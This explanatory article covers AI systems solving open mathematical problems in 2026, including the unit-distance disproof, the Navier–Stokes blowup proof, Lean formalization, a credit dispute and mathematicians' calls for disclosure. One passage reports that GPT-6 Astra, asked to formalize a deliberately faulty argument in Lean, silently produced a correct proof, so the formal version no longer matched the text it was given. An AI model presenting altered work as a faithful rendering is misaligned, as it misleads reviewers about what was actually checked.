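# The more than 100 open mathematical problems solved by OpenAI's internal model in September 2026

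## Open problems, computer-checked proofs and what AI had solved by August 2026

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, did not list the problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and put a larger set of the model's manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number of results as 372. The October release is the main evidence for what the unreleased model had solved.

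### Open problems and their solutions

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question for which nobody has published a proof or a disproof. "Long-standing" has no agreed threshold, but for a set of results in August 2026, OpenAI chose problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Age is only a rough guide to difficulty. A question can stay open for fifty years because hundreds of people have tried and failed to answer it, or because hardly anyone has tried.

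Some open problems are named after the person who posed them, such as Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture from 1980. Specialists also keep lists. Group theorists, who study symmetry, record their problems in the Kourovka Notebook. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, takes many of its group theory entries from the Notebook. The best-known list in the AI debate consists of problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before his death in 1996 and often offered prize money for solutions. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems there on 17 October 2026, of which 645 were open and 576 resolved. Of the resolved problems, 336 were proved, 139 were disproved and the rest were answered in some other way. The seven Millennium Prize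 problems have each had a prize of $1 million since May 2000 (Willison, 2026). One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859.

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about, and Weil deleted the post, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Two months later Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open, solved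 four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

A full resolution is a proof or disproof of the problem as its author originally stated it. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles fully resolved the problem in the 1990s by proving this for every such n. A partial result settles a special case or a weaker statement, as Leonhard Euler did for n = 3 more than two centuries before Wiles. A counterexample is a single object that shows a general conjecture to be false. Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this in 1966 by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

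A counterexample to the original statement therefore also fully resolves the problem, though mathematicians often learn less from it than from a proof. It can also leave a related question open. Erdős's sum-product conjecture is, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. Four mathematicians disproved it for real numbers in 2026, but it remains open for whole numbers.

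### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. An author can skip a step temporarily by writing "sorry" in its place, so a finished proof has a sorry count of zero. A result is formalized when its proof has been written in Lean and the kernel has accepted it.

When Lean accepts a proof, the statement as written in Lean follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file uses. A person must still confirm that this formal statement means the same thing as the original problem, because the two can differ slightly. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a careless formula with subtraction can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical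 Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that the publisher advertises. Lean's kernel can't check the last of these, because whether a result is new or important depends on the literature.

### The unit-distance conjecture

Until May 2026, AI systems had mostly solved lesser Erdős problems, and only a few of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported success rates of one to two percent, based on a database of attempts. A second DeepMind team resolved 9 of 353 problems that spring, for a few hundred dollars each. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model, earlier than the internal model of September, had disproved a conjecture that most people in the field knew and believed.

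The question is how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine points, which form 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. Erdős found in 1946 that a large grid gives more pairs if the unit is longer than the distance between nearest neighbours. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5: four along the rows and columns, and eight from the 3-4-5 right triangle. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these unit distances, giving about 6n pairs, compared with about 2n from nearest neighbours. The best distances are square roots of numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways. Such numbers have many prime factors that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, like 5, 13 and 17. With the best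 choice, the count reaches n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. Since log log n grows without limit, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the count rises only slightly faster than n.

Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of unit distances among n points in the plane is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper bound, from Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter in 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3). Disproving the conjecture requires a fixed ε > 0 and an infinite sequence of ever larger arrangements of points, each with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. A single arrangement is not enough, because the conjecture is about how the maximum grows with n.

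OpenAI's model found such a sequence. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version, which appears with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their argument starts from the old grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The quotient of these two factors, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, has absolute value 1, so adding it to any point moves that point by exactly one unit. Every such quotient gives unit distances, and Erdős in effect obtained more of them by using more primes.

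The new construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system, using a sequence of number fields (larger relatives of the Gaussian system) of increasing degree. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of mirror-image factors. If each pair allows k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. These factors are "ideals", a generalization of numbers, and a combination need not correspond to an actual number. But the ideals fall into a limited number of classes, h, so at least (k + 1)^f/h combinations must share a class, and dividing members of that class by one another leads to that many actual numbers of absolute value 1.

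For this to help, h must not grow too fast. The proof uses the "class field towers" of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, which supply infinitely many fields in which h stays below some fixed constant raised to the power f. A large enough k then outweighs h. The next step is to turn the numbers into points in the plane. The whole numbers of the field, after rescaling, form a regular lattice in a space of f complex dimensions. The proof takes the lattice points inside a bounded window and keeps only one complex coordinate of each, which projects them onto the plane. Pairs that differ by one of the special numbers are one unit apart in the plane, because in these fields such a number has absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The number of points is at most A^f and the number of unit distances is at least about B^f, for constants with B larger than A, so the exponent stays above 1 however large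 f becomes.

In the simplified proof, the gain ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised it to 0.014114 (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). So the conjecture is false, but the true exponent is still unknown and could lie anywhere between Sawin's and 4/3.

Nobody had found the counterexample before partly because most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove Erdős right. Sawin gives a more technical reason. If one fixes a number field and lets the primes grow, as Erdős did, every field gives the same bound to leading order, so there is no sign that a higher degree might help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found it too daunting to pursue. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if somebody had asked them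 to spend equal time looking for one, but that nobody would have had a reason to ask. She also objected that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work.

Timothy Gowers at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until one worked, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Still, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Bloom was also impressed but a little let down, because the construction yields no new geometric tools. Whether a result was a proof or a counterexample mattered a good deal to both mathematicians, and it also matters when judging the larger batches that followed.

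Lean proofs of the result came soon after. *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives one in 14,831 lines. It takes two earlier theorems about class field towers as given, and both were compared by hand with the original papers. Another formal proof, plby's *Erdos90*, is on GitHub.

### The ten results of 1 August

On 1 August OpenAI published ten further results, this time from an early version of Astra, the model family it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. This model was also different from the one whose training began on 28 August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results as follows.

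| Problem | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | High-dimensional geometry | New upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill space |
| Binary and spherical codes | Coding theory | Exponentially better upper bounds on the size of codes |
| Non-sofic groups | Group theory | Proof that such groups exist |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Operator algebras | Disproof |
| Computing the permanent | Arithmetic circuit complexity | New lower bounds, of order n⁴/log n for formulas |
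| Parallel repetition | Quantum complexity | Exponential theorem for general two-player quantum games |
| Closest vector problem | Lattice cryptography | Proof that even approximate solutions are hard to compute |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | High-dimensional geometry | Maximum volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | Extremal combinatorics | Faster than exponential growth, which resolves Erdős problem 183 |
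| Compactness and degeneracy conjectures | Extremal combinatorics | Counterexamples, which resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The non-sofic group drew the most attention. In algebra, a group records the symmetries of an object and how they combine. Roughly, a group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set, such as the deck of cards in SiliconANGLE's comparison, can approximate it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and mathematicians did not know whether every group was sofic until the model constructed one that is not. Connes had conjectured that an associated algebra uniquely identifies each group in a certain rigid class. The model produced infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. The Ramsey result concerns networks in which every link has one of a fixed number of colours. Past a certain size, such a network must contain a triangle of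 a single colour, and that size grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours.

Three entries in the table are partial, so OpenAI's phrase "new results" is more accurate than the headlines, which spoke of ten solved problems. The sphere-packing bound improves on one that had stood since 1978, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* (2026), but the maximum density in high dimensions remains unknown. The entries on codes and on the permanent also improve a bound without settling the problem. Bloom nevertheless called the set "big news" and ranked it above the unit-distance result.

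OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten, none of which contained "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Human readers also checked the manuscripts. Sienicki and Sienicki, who took part, found no confirmed error in a main result across 18 assessments. One reviewer did ask for a major revision of the Ehrhart chapter, despite its complete formal proof, because the analytic passages were too compressed to follow in full. At least one objection was mistaken. Reviewers had objected to the chapter on quantum games because their software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which they later noticed.

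Other mathematicians quickly built on the ten. A stronger hardness theorem for the closest vector problem raised the approximation factor from n^(1/400) to almost n^(1/8). *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) gives a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture, consisting of a single pair of groups. According to the paper, specialists had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad, and Cyril Houdayer had already proposed a narrower one.

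The reported cost was low, though accounts differ on what it covers. OpenAI's page puts the total cost of tokens, the units of text it charges for, at roughly $2,000 for "these problems". SiliconANGLE took that to mean all ten together, while Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean less than $2,000 for each. OpenAI's wording favours the lower reading, about $200 a problem. Either figure is the cost of finding the solutions, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success.

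On 23 August, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theory blog, reported a rumour from San Francisco that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. The blogger did not know how well placed the source was and allowed for confirmation bias. On Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) used the rumoured figure to calculate a success rate of about 2%. That rate is believable because it is close to those for Erdős problems earlier in the year, but it could easily be too low even if the 500 is right, since the team may have solved more than ten. OpenAI had called the ten "a selection", and a reader of the blog had heard that plenty of other results were still unpublished.

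Anthropic's model Claude also helped solve an open problem, the search for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The research group Epoch AI marked it as solved on 12 August, with credit to three people and Claude. AI had made little progress on the deepest of Erdős's problems. Bloom picked out 68 of the 652 open in August as especially interesting and difficult and, according to Epoch AI, estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five of that calibre. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom then tested five AI models on the 68, with a budget of $300 per problem, and accepted only Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

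## The model's first weeks and the Navier–Stokes problem

The internal model had resolved a Millennium Prize problem eight days after its training began on 28 August. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On Tuesday 1 September, the company's researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems. Their new model was already doing far better than earlier ones on mathematical benchmarks, so they set it to work on all the open prize problems and a few other important questions. Copies of the model worked as a large team of agents that could run code, look things up and message one another. On Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, one group had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the result in Lean and check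 it. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, while the internal model was still in training.

### The equations and the question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u(x, t) is the velocity of the fluid at the point x and time t. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Its first term, ∂u/∂t, is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u is the change due to the parcel moving to where the velocity is different. On the right, p is the pressure, and −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The constant ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. Δu compares the velocity at a point with the average around it, so νΔu evens out differences in velocity. The last term, f, is an external force, such as gravity or the push of a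 propeller. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. A finite-time singularity, or blowup, occurs when a flow is smooth before some time T but its top speed grows without bound as time approaches T. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid at that point. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist for all time in a generalized sense. The open question became whether these solutions also stay smooth.

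Viscosity slows a fluid down and the fluid's energy is limited, but the limit on energy doesn't rule out a singularity, because a small, fast flow can have very little energy. If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, then so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive number λ. With λ = 10, the new flow is a copy of the original that is a tenth of the size, moves ten times as fast and takes a hundredth of the time. Kinetic energy is half the integral of |u|² over space. The copy's squared speed is 100 times as large and its volume is a thousandth of the original, so it has a tenth of the energy.

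Suppose a flow could turn itself into a tenth-size copy, then a hundredth-size copy, and so on. The steps would take 1 + 1/100 + 1/10,000 + … units of time, a finite total, and the speed would rise tenfold at each step. The flow's energy and the energy it loses to viscosity would both fall tenfold at each step, so the flow would never run out of energy. In two dimensions, the area shrinks only 100-fold and the copy has as much energy as the original. Mathematicians have long known that smooth flows in the plane stay smooth.

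This argument leaves open whether any flow actually behaves this way. Terence Tao strengthened it by constructing a blowup for an averaged version of the equations that has the same energy balance, so a proof that flows always stay smooth would have to use something about the true equations besides energy. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) cites theorems that rule out broad classes of blowup through exact shrinking copies when no force acts on the fluid.

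### Which statement OpenAI proved

Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, which contains four statements. Proving any one of them resolves the problem. Under statements A and B, every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever if there is no external force. A covers unbounded space, and B covers a box whose opposite sides join up. C and D are the corresponding claims that smoothness can break down, and they allow an external force. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that C requires some smooth initial velocity and smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.

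OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and deduces D. For every positive viscosity, its main theorem gives a smooth force that acts on a fluid initially at rest and is zero outside a bounded region of space and time. The flow stays smooth until time 1 and its energy stays bounded, but its speed grows without bound as time 1 approaches.

The force is essential, since a fluid at rest would otherwise stay at rest. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the result does not settle the unforced statements. Every smooth flow could still stay smooth when no force acts on it, and according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), most people have that question in mind when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. But Fefferman's text allows a force, so OpenAI's proof fully resolves the problem as the institute stated it.

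For the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity, the agents did find a smooth initial velocity from which a singularity develops without any force. OpenAI's companion paper on this result describes earlier work by Tarek Elgindi and others, in which singularities developed in unbounded space from initial velocities with only slightly more than one derivative.

### How the construction works

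It is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and then use the equation to calculate the force required to produce it. Normally that force becomes infinite too. OpenAI's proof constructs a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without bound but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

The centre of the flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes upwards and downwards. The fluid carries its angular momentum to a smaller radius and so spins faster, although viscosity carries some of that momentum back out. Let τ = 1 − t be the time left before the singularity, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The radius of the core is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h). Multiplying the volume by the squared speed gives an energy of order τ^(1/2−3h), which tends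 to zero. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times thinner, moves slightly more than ten times faster and has roughly a tenth of the energy. Because its height shrinks more slowly than its radius, the vortex also becomes more slender, and OpenAI compares it to spaghetti.

Far from the axis, the fluid only circles it, more slowly at greater distances. OpenAI chose this outer flow because it solves the equations exactly without an external force. The difficulty is in the ring-shaped region where the core meets the outer flow. The terms of the equations don't balance there, and an external force that made up the difference would become infinite at time 1.

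To restore the balance, the construction adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses to the ring. The velocity of a pulse averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum it transports does not. Fluid in a pulse rotates faster than its surroundings where it moves outward and more slowly where it moves inward, so both motions carry angular momentum outward. The amount depends on the square of the pulse's amplitude, so changing the amplitude never reverses the direction of transport. The required transport T has two components, one for rotation and one for vertical motion, and the proof uses two families of pulses to supply it. If the families transport momentum in the directions v₁ and v₂, then T must equal c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ with both coefficients positive. Much of the paper is devoted to adjusting the shape of the vortex until this is possible everywhere in the ring.

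The pulses draw their energy from the vortex. An exponentially small external force starts each one, and differences in the speed of the surrounding fluid make it grow. These differences also gradually shorten its wavelength until viscosity damps it faster than it grows. A vortex with perfect mirror symmetry would not amplify the pulses enough at its middle height, so OpenAI gave the vortex a slight upward bias.

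The pulses cancel the largest part of the imbalance but create smaller errors, partly because they interact and partly because each has to fade in and out. The proof then reduces the error with a cycle of four corrections, which it repeats infinitely many times. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error after each cycle is at most a constant times q^(hσ−K), where q tends to zero at the singularity. K depends on how many derivatives one takes of the error but not on the number of cycles. σ starts at 1/5 and rises by 1/10 with each cycle, so the exponent eventually exceeds any chosen value. Each new correction acts only in a smaller neighbourhood of the singularity, so the proof can add up infinitely many of them. The remaining force tends to zero, along with all its derivatives, at the point where the speed becomes infinite.

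To complete the proof, OpenAI smoothly cuts off the flow at a distance from the axis. It then shows that any other smooth solution with bounded energy and the same force and initial state must match this flow until time 1. That solution would blow up too, so no smooth solution lasts for all time. Since the flow occupies a bounded region, it also fits inside the box of statement D.

### Ten thousand agents

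OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on statements A and B and others on C and D. OpenAI also included problems it considered easier, such as blowup for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved the unforced version of that problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. While they were working, OpenAI switched them to a version of the model with more training.

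People therefore chose where to spend the computing power and passed ideas between groups. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to condense each group's most useful findings and put them into later prompts, which OpenAI says drew on the agents' own intermediate results. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this to a bumble bee's cross-pollination.

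The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages for all the problems. OpenAI executives said the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives an outside guess of near $1 million for OpenAI's own computing cost. Even that estimate is at least 500 times the cost of each of the ten August results. Most of the results in the October release came from single-agent runs, so the Navier–Stokes effort is a poor guide to how the model solved its other problems.

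### What the Lean proof covers

The Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* proves statements C and D and the unforced Euler result. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct but show that the code does not follow the written proof step by step. In one lemma, the manuscript controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. They also find a pressure estimate for which the Lean code uses a different bound and argument.

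The same thing can happen with a faulty proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. It factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the right factors. An error in OpenAI's manuscript could disappear from the Lean version in the same way, though the three mathematicians don't say there is one. Their finding matters mostly to people who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas, since the theorem doesn't depend on either.

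### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the dispute over credit

The rumours of 1 September turned out to be about two mathematicians who were collaborating privately, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had not solved a Millennium Prize problem. They were extending a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the method as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a solution without a singularity, but together the layers produce a singularity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers gave a force that was not smooth.

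Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year on this obstacle, with extensive help from Claude and Codex. In mid-August they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids whose temperature varies. They also reported a result for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but withheld it because they had not finished verifying it.

OpenAI contacted them on 6 September, after checking its own proof. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize their priority in a joint announcement. Willison, summarizing Buckmaster's statement, writes that OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write a paper on its result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to exclude Alpöge because he worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to make their exchanges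 public, Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster released three papers and his account of the events. OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had taken up this line of research because it had heard about the pair's work, and whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI agrees that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. On training, OpenAI said that nobody had accessed their specific data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely.

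Accounts also differ on how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly, while Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's. Both descriptions have some basis. In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, cold, heavy fluid lies above warm, light fluid, and this instability amplifies oscillating layers. OpenAI's pulses also grow from an instability in the surrounding flow, on finer and finer scales. But in OpenAI's proof the shrinking vortex produces the infinite speed and the pulses keep the force smooth, whereas in the Spanish method the singularity comes from the cascade of layers itself.

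Comparing the proofs cannot settle whether the training data helped. The rumour may have helped on its own by suggesting that a solution was within reach. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can be enough for somebody to set AI agents looking for it. OpenAI had agents try to prove both smoothness and breakdown, so it did not necessarily know which answer to expect.

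OpenAI recognized the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution and that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't mention them in its survey of earlier work, but the companion paper on the Euler equations does.

### Later assessments

The most detailed response from specialists so far supports the result. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai call it "a major advance" and have rewritten the proof for other mathematicians. Their first paper covers only the construction of the vortex, yet it is longer than OpenAI's entire 166-page manuscript. It includes a new, simpler model of the core, but they claim no original mathematical contribution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) followed in November and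 covers the pulses. These papers are better evidence that the written argument works than the Lean code is, because the code departs from OpenAI's text.

*On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) is more cautious. It cites a proof that flows with complete symmetry around an axis stay smooth, and adds that the same holds with a smooth force confined to a bounded region. The paper concludes that if OpenAI's theorem is true, the mechanism must be very delicate. These results don't contradict OpenAI's theorem. OpenAI's vortex has this symmetry, but its pulses vary around the ring, so the complete flow isn't symmetric.

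According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, a solution qualifies for the Clay Institute's prize only if it appears in an approved academic outlet, withstands at least two years of scrutiny and gains broad acceptance among mathematicians. The institute therefore could not consider an award before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money.

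## The September announcement and what mathematicians asked OpenAI to disclose

OpenAI gave the September count in the opening sentence of a post about a new group of mathematicians who would advise the company on how to release such results. It wrote that twenty-four days after training began, the internal model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics", in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published no titles or proofs and did not say how many attempts had failed.

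The wording is vague. "Resolved" might include partial results. "Long-standing" might mean the ten years without progress that OpenAI had required in August, or something looser. "Most areas of mathematics" would be accurate even if nearly all the problems came from combinatorics and only one or two came from each of the other areas.

It is hard to judge how capable the model was without knowing how many problems it failed to solve. If it solved 100 problems out of 200, a mathematician could reasonably expect it to solve another problem of the same kind. But if it tried 10,000, the 100 it solved might mostly be questions that few people had ever worked on. OpenAI had also left out the failures when it published its ten results in August.

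### The 45% rate

OpenAI had published a success rate two weeks before the September count, though for a different purpose. Its 21 September post links the words "pace of its progress" to a part of the Navier–Stokes announcement that compares the internal model with GPT-6 Astra on open mathematical problems. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news item from the day after that announcement, describes a chart of pass rates on a selected set of open problems. The internal model's highest rate was close to 48%, almost three times Astra's best, which must have been about 16%.

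This chart is the most likely source of a 45% success rate that the mathematician Elliot Glazer gave on X. Leech and colleagues link to Glazer's post and trace the figure to OpenAI's "earlier announcement", but they don't say what it is a percentage of. The gap between 45% and 48% is small enough that Glazer may have used a different point on the chart. If the figure does come from the chart, it is a pass rate on problems that OpenAI selected, not the share of all open problems that the model can solve. There is also no sign that the 100 or more problems in the September count were 45% of those OpenAI tried.

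A pass rate can also be ambiguous, because researchers often run a model several times on each problem and average the results. A model would then score 50% if it always solved half the problems and never solved the others, or if it solved every problem in half of its attempts. If OpenAI averaged over attempts, the share of problems that the model solved at least once could be well above 48%. Open problems also have no answer key, so the rate depends on how reliably people or programs judged the proofs.

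The problems in OpenAI's set were probably not the hardest available. Astra solved 3% of Thomas Bloom's selection of 68 hard Erdős problems, and its best rate on OpenAI's set was about five times as high. A larger budget could explain some of the difference, but easier problems are the more natural explanation.

If the model solved its 100 problems at the 45 to 48% rate in the September chart, OpenAI would have tried a little over 200. This estimate is uncertain because the chart dates from 8 September, the model kept training afterwards, and OpenAI has not linked the 100 problems to the set in the chart. Leech and colleagues compare the 45% with the rate for the October release, 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and find the later rate much lower. A small selected set and a list of thousands can differ greatly in difficulty, so the lower rate doesn't mean the model got worse.

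### Which problems the count may have included

OpenAI announced an unforced singularity for the Euler equations on 8 September. Apart from Navier–Stokes, which OpenAI counted separately, this is the only named result that can confidently be dated before 21 September. The problem is old and well known, so it fits the description of the September count, but OpenAI may have left it out because it had presented the result as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

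Most of the other problems are probably in the October release. On 21 September the new advisory group wrote that its current task was to advise OpenAI on releasing "a large number of significant results" from the internal model, and OpenAI later wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice for the October release.

However, the October release is far larger than the September count, even without its partial results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions, compared with the "more than 100" it announced in September. The model may have solved many of these problems in the two weeks between the announcements. OpenAI may also have counted more cautiously in September, leaving out proofs it had not finished checking.

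The dates on the October manuscripts may not show when the results were found, since they could also mark the day somebody finished or revised a draft. The manuscript on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function is dated 30 September, and the one on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is dated 6 October. If these were the dates of discovery, neither result would be part of the September count.

At least one of the dates almost certainly marks a revision. The proof for Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other results in the release. The manuscript for one of them, about elliptic curves, is dated 7 October, a day after both the paper that relies on it and OpenAI's release. The model must have had some version of the elliptic-curve result earlier, so a late date doesn't exclude a result from the September count. A date before 21 September would be better evidence that a result belongs in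 the count, because revising a manuscript normally moves its date forward.

### The mathematicians' statement and the advisory group

Mathematicians had begun to organize before OpenAI announced the count of solved problems. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that using famous open problems as AI benchmarks damages mathematics, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

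The disagreement is partly about what a solution is for. A company that uses an open problem as a benchmark mainly needs to know whether its model solved it. Mathematicians also want ideas they can use elsewhere, and they expect a proof to have an author who understands it and can answer questions about it. Melanie Matchett Wood, the Harvard mathematician who had criticized the citations in OpenAI's unit-distance paper, told The Harvard Crimson that AI output often includes plagiarism and fails to present its ideas clearly, and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for it.

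OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined to join a board of OpenAI's own and, with the company's agreement, set up an independent group and invited others. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog on 21 September, the same day as OpenAI's post. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, known as AGMAI. Its nine members are:

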